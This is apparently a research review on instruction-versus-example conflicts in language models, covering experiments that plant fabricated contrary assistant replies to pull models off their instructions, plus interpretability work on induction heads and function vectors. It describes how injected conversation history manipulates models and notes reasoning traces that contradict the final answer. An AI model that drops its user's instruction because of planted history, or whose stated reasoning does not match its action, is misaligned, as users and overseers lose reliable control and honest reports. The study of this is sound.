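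| Instruction | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply "USA" | 8% | 10% | 99% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% |
| Write about geography | 42% | 79% | 51% |
| Write about an animal | 40% | 94% | 73% |
| Average of the eight free-text conditions | 38% | 57% | 70% |

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied replies make the instruction more robust and that attention to the question does not. This is convincing for Gemma and GPT-5.2, because switching to varied text helped them a great deal and having to read the question helped only a little.

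Llama 3.3 did the opposite, following the instruction nearly every time when the planted replies were a single repeated word and much less often when they varied. Camassa and Shiller describe it as near its ceiling on both follow-up tests, but 51% and 73% are far below a ceiling. Llama 3.1 also did worse on free text than on fixed phrases in the main experiment. Varied replies therefore seem to help only models that repetition easily sways.

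The varied replies were also longer than the single words. Planting the same long paragraph every time, or a different single word every time, would show whether length or variety matters, but the study did neither. Camassa and Shiller suspect that attention heads that copy repeated tokens dominate when every reply is identical, and that function vectors, the internal patterns that make a model carry out a task, remain more effective when the text varies.

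### Instructions that suit the model

Claude Opus 4.6 followed the instruction 87% of the time when it had to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round", but 6% of the time when it had to say "I hate being helpful" or "The earth is flat". Its 49% average in the main table almost completely hides this split, and implies a rate of about 60% for the neutral "USA" instruction.

No other model had a gap this wide. The gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 for GPT-5.2, 1 for Llama 3.3 and zero for Gemma-3 27B. Across all the models, the instruction to love being helpful averaged 32% and the instruction to hate it 18%. The round-earth instruction averaged 33% and the flat-earth instruction 23%.

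This looks like the effect of a prior, as with flipped labels. The model's training makes it more likely to say that the earth is round, so the training reinforces the instruction when the instruction is to say that, and reinforces the planted replies when the instruction is to say that the earth is flat.

Camassa and Shiller conclude that models are more reliable when an instruction agrees with their trained preferences. But even their shortest prompts contained one contrary turn, so they did not measure how often Opus would say "I hate being helpful" if nothing in the prompt opposed it. Opus failed to follow instructions that conflicted with its trained preferences in 94% of trials, and some of those failures may be due to the preferences alone rather than the contrary turns.

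In free text, the effect was less consistent. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction to express a liking for being helpful 48 points more often than the instruction to express a dislike of it, and Sonnet 36 points more often. For Opus, the difference was one point. Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express a *dislike* 51 points more often, which is hard to reconcile with a simple explanation based on trained values.

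### Training and reasoning

The developer of OLMo 3.1 32B publishes versions from successive stages of training, which makes the model useful for finding out where resistance to contrary turns comes from. Camassa and Shiller tested three of them. The first had only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample replies. The second added direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The third added reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

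DPO, the preference-training stage, made the biggest difference, mainly when OLMo had seen only one contrary turn. In that case, it raised the instruction-following rate from 43% to 85% on fixed phrases and from 30% to 94% on free text. The average over all lengths rose much less, from 4% to 11% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 22% on free text, and the final stage added nothing. By 16 contrary turns, all three versions had stopped following the fixed-phrase instructions altogether.

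Reasoning before the reply had a much larger effect in the two models that Camassa and Shiller tested both ways:

| Model | Fixed phrases | Free text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 64% | 92% |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 4% |
| Hermes-4 70B, reasoning | 68% | 60% |

These figures come from the paper's table on reasoning, and some differ in its other tables. GPT-5.2 without reasoning is at 17% on fixed phrases here but 10% in the main results, and with reasoning it is at 64% here but 53% in a table on sampling. Camassa and Shiller don't explain the differences. Reasoning produced a large improvement whichever figures are right, and it also helped Hermes keep following the instruction through more contrary turns. Without reasoning, Hermes was at or below 50% after one contrary turn, and with reasoning it took 31 turns on fixed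 phrases and 22 on free text to fall that far.

Hermes wrote out its reasoning, which shows how it sometimes ended up following the pattern anyway. In the translation prompt with 43 French replies, it began by answering the question about teeth, then noted that it was supposed to translate the question, and wrote the correct Russian sentence. It then reviewed the earlier French replies and alternated repeatedly between attributing the mistake to the user and to the assistant. It finally concluded that the user had made the mistake and must have meant French, so it replied in French.

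In another conversation, the instruction was to say "USA" and the planted replies were "EU". Hermes called those replies a mistake and wrote, "From now on, every answer should be 'USA'," but still replied "EU".

In another trace, Hermes was instructed to say "I hate being helpful" after eight replies of "I love being helpful". It speculated that the assistant's programming ruled out negative statements, and gave the positive phrase again. The only evidence for this mistaken theory was the earlier replies, which the experimenters had written.

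The French reply follows from the reasoning before it, even if that reasoning is wrong about the user. The "EU" reply contradicts its preceding reasoning, so no theory about what the user wanted can explain it. Camassa and Shiller don't say how common either kind of failure was. A model's written reasoning can also leave out whatever determined its answer.

### Can models predict what they will do?

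Camassa and Shiller also asked each model to predict whether it would follow the instruction or the pattern in the tests with fixed-phrase instructions. They asked this after the contrary turns, just before the final question.

The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but this is limited evidence of self-knowledge. The models followed the instruction in only 26.8% of these trials, so predicting the pattern every time would have been right 73.2% of the time. The models came close to doing that, predicting they would follow the instruction in only 14.3% of trials. Gemini 2.5 Flash always predicted the pattern and always followed it, so it scored 100%. Llama 3.3 followed the instruction in 93.1% of trials but predicted this in only 13.8%, and its predictions were right in just 20.6%.

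Making a prediction also changed how often some models then followed the instruction. Sonnet's rate fell from 41% to 14% and Llama 3.1's from 89% to 66%, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33% and Kimi K2's from 13% to 33%. The request for a prediction mentions both the instruction and the pattern, so it may have reminded some models of the instruction. Sonnet predicted the pattern 95% of the time, so its prediction may have worked more like another contrary turn.

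### Failure or reasonable inference?

The contrary turns look like the assistant's own past replies rather than examples the user supplied, and the user kept asking questions without complaining about them. A human assistant might well conclude that the user was happy with French, so following the pattern could be sensible.

Several of the results are hard to explain this way, however. The user never complained in any condition, but GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 10% of the time when the planted replies were "EU" and 94% of the time when they were short passages about geography. If GPT-5.2 had been working out what the user wanted, it is hard to see why repeating a single word would have made so much difference. Four models also followed the instruction at most 50% of the time on fixed phrases after a single contrary turn, even though one wrong reply without a complaint is weak evidence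 that the user has changed their mind.

On average, reasoning made both models follow the instruction far more often, although in the translation example it led Hermes to guess that the user wanted the pattern. If the pattern were the better guess about the user's wishes, reasoning should also have made models follow it more often, because reasoning gives a model more room to work out what the user meant.

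The most direct test is the version of the prompt in which the user explains that the replies are planted. If a model follows the pattern only because it takes the replies as a sign of what the user wants, this explanation should stop it. Camassa and Shiller tried it with six models on the neutral instruction, using random sampling and 15 trials at each length:

| Model | Without explanation | With explanation |
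| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3 12B | 14% | 54% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 52% |

The first five models improved by 19 points on average. But Gemma-3 27B, Sonnet and Gemini still said "EU" in most trials, even though the user had told them where those replies came from, so an inference about the user's wishes can explain at most part of their behavior. GPT-5.2 was probably the reasoning version, since it started at 73%, while the version without reasoning reached only 10% on the same instruction in the main experiment.

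Llama 3.3's score fell from 100% to 52% when it got the explanation. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise from the small number of trials, which is not convincing. With 15 trials at each of several lengths, a model that follows an instruction every time would not drop to 52% by chance. The explanation names the planted word, "EU", which might have made the model more likely to produce it, but nobody has tested this.

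Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran an experiment in which the planted replies don't suggest any alternative task. They gave the model a list of words, each paired with a number, and in every turn named a word whose number the model had to add to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong. They scored the model only on whether it correctly updated the previous total, so it did not lose points for inheriting a wrong one.

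The more errors the researchers planted, the more new errors the models made by turn 100. The researchers also tested error-free histories of the same length, which separates the effect of bad replies from that of a long conversation. Camassa and Shiller's study lacks this comparison. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 235B were nearly perfect after 100 turns if the earlier totals were right, but got steadily worse as more of them were wrong. Nobody who asks for a sum wants arithmetic mistakes, so these models weren't inferring a different request from the examples.

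Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on were unaffected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to the earlier answers. That may be why reasoning solved the problem completely for Qwen3 but only partly for Hermes, which went through the planted replies one by one. Asking models to check their own work did not fully fix the problem, but removing the earlier turns from the prompt reduced it.

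### Replies the model really wrote

Planted replies are artificial, and Camassa and Shiller leave open whether the same thing happens in ordinary use. Three other studies from 2026 suggest that models do imitate replies they wrote themselves. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, treat their own earlier responses as examples to copy and so explore too little. The tendency was stronger when the agents could see more of their history. Training them to prefer responses less influenced by that history improved their performance.

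*Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) reports something similar in conversations where the user adds instructions along the way. The researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the reply before it. Most resembled it strongly, which could happen even when the earlier reply was wrong or out of date.

*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how a model's own earlier replies affect its accuracy by removing them from the prompt. Models received 48 math word problems in pieces, one per turn, and each turn had to give a final answer or say that they needed more information. GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of the problems with its earlier replies in the prompt and 90% with only the user's messages. Mistral-7B went from 6% to 35%, and Llama-4 Scout from 85% to 96%, though this last difference was not statistically significant. These are small or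 older models, and removing the replies also shortens the prompt, which may account for some of the gain.

Mistral's failures look much like those in the planted conversations. After several replies that it needed more information, it often gave another in the last turn, when the user had already provided everything necessary.

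## How do instructions and examples change each other's meaning?

"USA" and "EU" are easy to tell apart, so Camassa and Shiller could count every reply as either following the instruction or not. In other prompts, the instruction affects which pattern a model picks up from the examples, or an example affects how the model interprets the instruction. The model can then give an answer that neither the instruction nor the examples would have produced alone.

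### Instructions on top of ambiguous examples

Suppose a prompt contains 16 reviews. Eight praise films and are labeled "1", and eight criticize restaurants and are labeled "0". The labels could stand for praise and criticism, or for films and restaurants. Si, Friedman and colleagues gave prompts like this to two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023). They tested each model on 1,200 items for which the two interpretations give opposite answers, such as rave reviews of restaurants. If a model labels a rave restaurant review "1", it is going by sentiment, and if it answers "0", it is going by the review's subject.

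For any rule *h*, they computed the model's accuracy on that rule:

accuracy on *h* = (1 / 1,200) × Σ 1[*f*(*x*) = *h*(*x*)]

Here *f*(*x*) is the label the model gives item *x*, *h*(*x*) is the label the rule gives, and the bracket is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Since there are two labels and the rules always disagree, the accuracies on the two rules add to 100%. A score near 50% may mean the model has no preference, but it is as hard to interpret here as in the flipped-label tests.

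Sentiment beat nearly every rival rule. Si and colleagues then tried to steer the models away from it. In one version, they put an instruction before the examples, such as to answer "1" if the review ends with an exclamation mark and "0" if it ends with a period. In another, they gave no instruction but replaced half of the examples with clarifying ones, where the two rules disagreed and the label followed the intended rule. These are the shares of text-davinci-002's answers that still followed sentiment:

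| Intended rule | No steering | Instruction | Clarifying examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the review | 92.4% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Words in capitals | 98.4% | 61.7% | 56.2% |
| Contains "food" or "nice" | 97.8% | 68.6% | 65.7% |
| Length | 98.6% | 81.1% | 76.1% |
| Final punctuation | 99.1% | 85.4% | 98.0% |
| Average | 97.3% | 61.1% | 60.4% |

The instruction about punctuation is compatible with all 16 examples, but the model still went by sentiment 85.4% of the time.

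The clarifying examples for punctuation had even less effect. Punctuation now matched all 16 labels, while sentiment matched only eight, no better than chance, but the model still followed sentiment in 98.0% of its answers. The study tested instructions and clarifying examples separately, so it doesn't show what they would have done together.

The source rule's row lowers both averages considerably. Without it, sentiment's average share would be about 73% with an instruction and 72% with clarifying examples. The source rule also makes it hard to attribute everything to the strength of the bias, because the model preferred sentiment to source 92.4% of the time, yet one instruction almost completely removed that preference.

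A better explanation may be that the model had trouble detecting some of the features. Si and colleagues found that it was difficult to steer the model towards features unrelated to a text's meaning, such as its length. They also tried adding a short explanation before each label, for example that the review ends with an exclamation mark and the answer is therefore 1, which prompts the model to name the punctuation before it answers. Sentiment's share fell to 50.5%, but punctuation's share was still only 49.5%, about what a model would score if it couldn't tell the two marks apart. The prior probably matters too, since people who label reviews usually want to know whether the reviews are positive or negative.

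Instructions worked well when text-davinci-002 had no strong preference between features. When it could sort comments either by toxicity or by another feature, such as the religion mentioned, it used toxicity 45.9% of the time with no instruction and 23.0% of the time when the instruction named the other feature.

Instructions had little effect on the base model, and sometimes they had the opposite of the intended effect. Given only examples, davinci chose sentiment over source 56.1% of the time. Adding an instruction to go by source raised that figure to 77.6%. The instruction contains the word "review", which the examples did not, and that word may have been enough to suggest sentiment classification.

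Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, gave people and language models an easier version of this problem. Each prompt had two labeled sentences, such as "The duck is in the canyon", which mentions both an animal and an outdoor location. The instruction either named the feature that mattered or replaced it with "[category withheld]". When it named the feature, people were perfect on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and its successor did nearly as well. The other models, including base models of similar size, did poorly.

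So text-davinci-002 could use an instruction to interpret ambiguous examples, at least when both features were simple matters of meaning and neither was a familiar task. Tamkin and colleagues left out features like periods and capital letters because people might find them much easier to represent than models do.

People had a bias of their own. When they weren't told the category, they mostly scored about 50%, as expected. But when one of the two features was whether the sentence contained a negation, they chose the negation feature every time.

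Tamkin and colleagues also showed that a model can learn to resolve this kind of ambiguity. They trained davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the tasks, and it then matched text-davinci-002 on the remaining two. Training on similar prompts with only one possible reading didn't help.

### One sentence after an instruction

If someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, they probably no longer want tea, even though they never took the instruction back. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* uses this example to introduce a 2026 experiment on one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The researchers told the model to interpret one word as if it were another, inserted a sentence without comment, and then asked the model to complete a different sentence.

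The experiment used 30 words (ten nouns, ten verbs and ten adjectives) and paired each with every other in both directions, making 870 pairs. For example, the instruction might be to interpret "letter" as "mouse", and the sentence to complete might be "The cat chased the tiny gray ___". Here "letter" is the instructed word and "mouse" is the ordinary one. With no inserted sentence, the instruction raised the average probability of the instructed word from 0% to 59% and lowered that of the ordinary word from 18% to 2%.

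A sentence inserted without any instruction did almost nothing. "The letter eats crumbs" might suggest that "letter" now means "mouse", but it raised the probability of "mouse" by 5 percentage points and hardly changed that of "letter". After an instruction, though, sentences like these often had large effects:

| Relation | Instruction | Inserted sentence | Effect on the completion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
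| Reinforcing | "letter" means "mouse" | The letter eats crumbs | almost none |
| Contradicting | "mouse" means "letter" | The letter eats crumbs | the preferred word switches from "mouse" to "letter" |
| Competing | "letter" means "mouse" | The mouse eats crumbs | the preferred word switches from "letter" back to "mouse" |
| Compatible | "mouse" means "letter" | The mouse eats crumbs | "mouse" becomes less probable, "letter" hardly changes |

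The reinforcing sentence uses the word as the instruction requires, so it adds nothing new. The contradicting sentence implies the reverse of the instructed meaning, and the model follows the sentence. The competing sentence is ordinary English, but it calls a mouse a "mouse" just after the instruction has made "letter" the word for one. The compatible sentence only shows that "mouse" still has its old meaning, which it could keep while also standing for "letter", so it weakens the instruction without reversing it.

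In one reworded version of the test, run on 56 pairs, a single sentence changed a word's average probability by as much as 52 percentage points. Most of the models in Camassa and Shiller's study abandoned a free-text instruction only after several turns that went against it.

A simpler explanation, that the model favors whichever of the two words it has just seen in a sentence, would explain only the first three rows of the table. In the fourth, the inserted sentence contains "mouse", but the probability of "mouse" goes down. This explanation also can't account for why "The letter eats crumbs" didn't raise the probability of "letter" when there was no instruction. The researchers don't claim that the model works out the four relations, and they leave open whether it reinterprets the words or is just more likely to repeat some of them.

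Reinterpretation looks doubtful because the instruction concerns how to read a word, while the test measures which word the model writes. One of the four rewordings told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. A model that obeyed this would have completed the sentences normally, so an inserted sentence would have had no effect to reverse. Yet the researchers report the same general pattern for every wording. Some of the apparent instruction-following here may just be an association between two words that the prompt mentions together.

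The results also come from one fairly small model answering without reasoning, and the 870 pairs reuse the same 30 words. Many of the pairs mix parts of speech, so some of the inserted sentences would have been ungrammatical as well as odd. It would be risky to assume that a larger model stops following a definition this easily.

### An instruction that only works alone

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, used a language model to write instructions for other prompts. They showed the model a few inputs with their answers, asked it to guess the instruction behind them, and kept the guesses that scored best when a model followed them without any examples.

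For a task whose examples paired words with rhymes, such as "sing" with "ring", this went wrong. Four of the five selected instructions asked the model to return the input word with its first letter or all of its letters capitalized. The scoring accepted this, since every word rhymes with itself. But when the researchers put examples of real rhymes after the instructions, accuracy collapsed:

| Instruction (shortened) | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with examples |
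| --- | --- | --- |
| Write a word that rhymes | 55% | 61% |
| Output the string with its first letter capitalized | 100% | 3% |
| Return the word with its first letter capitalized | 100% | 7% |
| Print the string with its first letter capitalized | 100% | 39% |
| Output the string in all caps | 99% | 37% |

A model that consistently followed the capitalizing instruction would have scored about 100%. If it had ignored the instruction and followed the examples, it should have scored close to the 61% in the first row. It scored 3%, so it can't have been doing either consistently. Zhou and colleagues don't print the replies, but the model could have mixed the two tasks and failed at both, for example by giving a capitalized word that doesn't rhyme.

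The model, a version of InstructGPT, was also very sensitive to wording. Asking it to output a string means the same here as asking it to print one, but accuracy was 3% with one wording and 39% with the other. Mismatches like this were rare, and on 21 of the study's 24 tasks, performance with the examples and the selected instruction was about the same as with the examples alone, or better.

### What people do with a bad instruction

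Webson and Pavlick argued in 2022 that models don't understand instructions as people do. They gave T5, T0 and GPT-3 pairs of sentences and checked whether the models could tell if the second followed from the first, a task known as natural language inference. The models did about as well with instructions for some other task, or with an irrelevant remark in place of an instruction, as with correct instructions. Webson and Pavlick assumed that people would do much worse with either of these than with correct instructions.

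Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, tested this assumption on online workers, who each answered one test item with "Yes" or "No". One item pairs a text stating that a male rabbit is a buck and a female rabbit is a doe with a second sentence stating that a female rabbit is a buck. The misleading instruction asks whether the two have lots of similar words. Someone following it should answer "Yes", but someone judging whether the second sentence follows from the first should answer "No". The researchers chose every misleading item so that the two tasks had opposite answers. Irrelevant remarks, such as one about single-family zoning, gave no task.

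The scores below are the median accuracies on inference, so a low score for misleading instructions means that people or models followed them:

| | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct instruction | 83% | 92% | 83% | 92% | 78% |
| Irrelevant remark | 71% | 54% | 71% | 71% | 76% |
| No instruction | 79% | 50% | 71% | 67% | 73% |
| Misleading instruction | 60% | 80% | 60% | 30% | 27% |

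People did nearly as well with an irrelevant remark as with a correct instruction. They saw two sentences, a question mark and a choice of "Yes" or "No", and seem to have guessed what the researchers wanted. Models' success with irrelevant remarks is therefore poor evidence that models don't understand instructions. The original argument still holds for misleading instructions, which people mostly followed and three of the four models mostly didn't.

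GPT-4's results in this table are similar to people's, but they varied a lot between instructions. When the instruction asked whether the second sentence had the same meaning as the first, people always answered that question, while GPT-4 always answered the inference question.

Webson and colleagues also ran a small pilot in which students answered 32 items under a single instruction. Some learned after each answer whether it was correct, always by the standard of inference. A student whose instruction was about paraphrasing soon reinterpreted it to fit the feedback, and noted that "comprehensiveness is not a factor", which is how inference differs from paraphrase. The students earned 25 cents for each correct answer, so they had good reason to trust the feedback over the instruction.

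Students found it much harder to reconcile the same feedback with an instruction to judge grammar. One never settled on a task and went with "a gut reaction", while another eventually decided that the researchers had asked the wrong question.

One student, who judged grammar without any feedback, reinterpreted the instruction even though nothing had contradicted it. All the sentences were grammatical, so the right answer was always "Yes". This made the instruction seem pointless, and the student grew suspicious. They concluded that "grammar" might also cover whether a sentence was valid given the text, and answered on that basis.

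Only eight students in the pilot got feedback, so it can't show how common any of this is. It does show that people can keep the words of an instruction while changing what those words mean, a possibility left out when instruction and examples are treated as strictly competing. In theory, models should be able to do something similar. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) treats an instruction that training never paired with the intended task as a fixed penalty, which the evidence from enough examples can outweigh.

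### A newer comparison with people

In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) tested how GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 use earlier feedback to interpret later instructions, and compared the models with people from a previous study. The task was to build structures from colored blocks. Some instructions were incomplete, such as "stack two blocks," given without a color just after the builder had made a blue tower. The natural guess is that the new blocks should also be blue.

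This kind of guess was always right with one speaker, Pia, but it was right for only 4 of the 12 incomplete instructions from the other, Lisa. The builder saw the intended structure after every attempt, and so should gradually have come to trust the same words less when Lisa said them.

Two speakers, Lisa and Pia, left out the same amount of information from their instructions, but guessing what was missing led to different results. On a confidence scale from 1 to 4, GPT-5.1 rated its answers to incomplete instructions 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia. The difference was 0.28 points for Gemini, 0.1 for Claude, and largest for people. None of the models lost confidence in Lisa's complete instructions, correctly, since those were reliable. When asked about the speakers afterwards, the models wrongly said that Lisa left out information more often.

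In a second version, the models could ask one question per instruction for 5 points. A correct structure earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, so asking and then building correctly was worth 5. Guessing with Pia was worth 10. Guessing with Lisa was worth about −3.3 on average, since the guess was right a third of the time:

(1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 10) ≈ −3.3

A builder who had worked out the difference would therefore ask Lisa about all 12 incomplete instructions and Pia about none. No model came close to this:

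| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12.00 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.50 | 9.50 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had adjusted its confidence the most, but it asked Lisa nothing. Gemini asked about practically everything, whoever was speaking.

The half of the human participants who asked at least one question asked questions in 37.1% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's, even though they got no reply and gained nothing by asking. The participants also faced no penalty for asking, so the comparison with the models is loose.

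## What happens inside a model when the two disagree?

Comparing prompts with replies shows which source a model followed, but not how the model produced its reply. Camassa and Shiller suspect that copying heads cause models to stop following an instruction so quickly when the planted reply is one repeated word. To test an explanation like this, researchers need access to the model's weights so they can read and change the numbers it computes while producing its answer. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from open models with about 70 billion parameters or fewer, released in 2025 or earlier.

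A language model processes text in layers. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

The attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward network works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state of the final token into probabilities for the next token. Since each head's output is one term in a sum, a researcher can delete it, or replace it with a value recorded from another prompt, and see how this affects the answer.

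### Induction heads and function vectors

An induction head continues a sequence that has already appeared in the prompt. If token A was followed by token B earlier and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) gives the example of a word split into "atten-" and "tion". When "atten-" appears a second time, the head attends to the earlier "tion" and raises its probability. This relies on a head in an earlier layer that records, at each position, which token came just before. The induction head can then find the position that was preceded by "atten-" and copy the token there.

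To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, gave models 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Nothing can predict the first half, but copying can predict the second. If *r*ᵢ is a token in the first copy and *r*′ᵢ is the same token in the second, a head's score is

induction score = Σ attention from *r*′ᵢ to *r*ᵢ₊₁

They summed over the 50 positions, averaged the sum over 1,000 random sequences, and rescaled it to lie between 0 and 1. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) uses a similar test. It counts a head as an induction head if its average attention is above 0.3, and reports 13 to 15 of them in ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters.

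In the "EU" conversations, the marker that opens each assistant message can serve as A and "EU" as B. After even one earlier "EU" reply, an induction head should promote "EU" when the marker appears again, whatever the instruction was.

Function vectors represent a task in a more general way. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted them in three steps. For a task such as giving the opposite of a word, they first ran the model on many prompts with correct examples and averaged each head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "small", which leaves the model with little idea of the task. Finally, they ran the model on a shuffled prompt, replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

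effect of head *a* = *f*(*p̃* | *a* := *ā*ₜ)[*y*] − *f*(*p̃*)[*y*]

Here *p̃* is the shuffled prompt, *ā*ₜ is the head's average output for task *t*, and *f*(…)[*y*] is the probability the model gives to the right answer *y*. They averaged this effect over prompts and tasks and kept the heads with the largest values, which in GPT-J meant 10 heads. The function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs:

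*v*ₜ = Σ *ā*ₜ

Adding this one vector to the hidden state about a third of the way through the model was often enough to make it do the task. These are average accuracies on six tasks, counting only questions that the model could answer with ten correct examples:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
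| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues also added the antonym vector while GPT-J completed ordinary sentences. One was "The word x can be understood as a synonym for", which GPT-J completed with an antonym 2.4% of the time on its own and 52.7% of the time with the vector. This comes close to a conflict between words and examples, since the vector came from examples of antonyms and the sentence called for a synonym. But GPT-J is a base model, and the researchers inserted the vector themselves. The result shows that a task representation can override a prompt's wording, but not that this happens when a model reads contrary examples.

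In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) used a function vector to make a model more likely to follow one set of examples over another. Their prompts had three examples of one task, such as antonyms, then two of translation into French, and then a new word. Given "salty", Llama-3.1-70B assigned a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to the antonym "sweet". Adding the antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.

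A function vector also partly encodes what the answers in its source prompts looked like. An antonym vector extracted from French prompts favored French antonyms, and one extracted from multiple-choice questions mostly promoted an opening bracket. Long runs of French replies could therefore plausibly build up a representation of "French" as well as one of "translate".

### Separate routes for instructions and examples

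Davidson and colleagues extracted function vectors from both instructions and examples to test whether models represent a task the same way in either case. Instructions have no labels to shuffle, so the researchers replaced them with random text of similar probability, Wikipedia passages, or instructions for other tasks, and averaged the results. They kept the rest of the procedure the same. When the prompt contained only the question, instruction vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

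They then compared the 20 most important heads for instructions with the 20 most important for examples. The two sets shared 7 heads in Llama-3.2-3B and 4 in Llama-3.1-8B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 from Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads would share only 0.4 on average. Still, most of the top heads for one kind of prompt were not among the top heads for the other.

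The top heads for instructions also had much smaller individual effects, which suggests that more of the model is involved in working out a task from an instruction. Davidson and colleagues also built mixed vectors, using either the output of the instruction heads on prompts with examples or the output of the example heads on prompts with instructions. The first mixture usually worked better. Apparently, the heads that matter for instructions also play a minor part in learning from examples, while the heads that matter for examples are less useful when the task is given as an instruction.

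Adding both vectors at once usually gave higher accuracy than adding either alone. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the chosen layer worked badly. But in some models, adding the same vector twice did about as well, so part of the benefit comes from the stronger intervention.

Instruction vectors depend much more on post-training than example vectors do. Davidson and colleagues found that vectors from examples worked in every version of OLMo 2 they tested, including the base model, while vectors from instructions improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after DPO, then changed little after the final reinforcement learning. Camassa and Shiller saw something similar in OLMo 3.1, where DPO did the most to help the model resist a single contrary turn. Davidson and colleagues also found no sign that post-training had changed the heads used for examples. If that holds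 more widely, post-training adds a way of following instructions and leaves the way of following examples mostly intact, so it would not be surprising that models can still follow the examples when the two conflict.

This remains a guess, because the instruction and the examples in the study always named the same task. The results show two partly separate routes to one answer, but not how a model settles a conflict between them. An obvious next experiment would be to extract a vector for "translate into Russian" from instructions and one for "translate into French" from examples, then add both at varying strengths. That would need care, because *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that instruction vectors are not additive, so the sum of two vectors may behave differently from a prompt that contains both requests.

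### Where false labels take effect

The evidence is better for conflicts between examples and a model's prior. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 examples in which every class consistently had the wrong label. They then used a method called the logit lens, which applies the last step of the model's calculation to the hidden state at each layer, to read off the answer the model would have given if it had stopped there.

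In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, prompts with correct and false labels gave similar accuracy through the first 13 layers on all but two datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with false ones. On all but one dataset, stopping after 16 layers gave more correct answers than running the whole model.

They then turned off parts of the later layers. These accuracies are averages over 14 datasets, scored against the true labels:

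| Model | False labels, full model | False labels, late heads off | False labels, late feed-forward off | Correct labels, full model | Correct labels, late heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL | 42.0% | 46.1% | 42.9% | 54.2% | 54.1% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.6% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 64.5% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.7% | 60.9% |

In GPT-J, much of the harm from the false labels came through the late attention heads. This effect did not appear in GPT-NeoX, so it does not hold for all models, even those of that period.

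Halawi and colleagues traced some of the damage in GPT-J to what they call false induction heads. In one toy dataset, the examples labeled vegetables as "sport". When the new item was "beet", these heads attended to the "sport" labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and raised the probability of "sport". Unlike ordinary induction heads, which need the same token to repeat, these heads respond to an item of the same kind.

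Setting the five strongest of these heads to zero, about 1% of the total, closed an average of 38.9% of the gap in accuracy between correct and false labels. Accuracy with correct labels hardly changed, and removing five random heads barely helped. The researchers had picked the heads using only the toy dataset, so it is impressive that the effect carried over to the other datasets. But when only half of the labels were false, removing the same heads closed just 15% of the gap.

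"Overthinking the Truth" calls the fall in accuracy "overthinking", on the view that the model computes the right answer and then imitates the wrong one. That description fits mislabeled data better than labels swapped on purpose.

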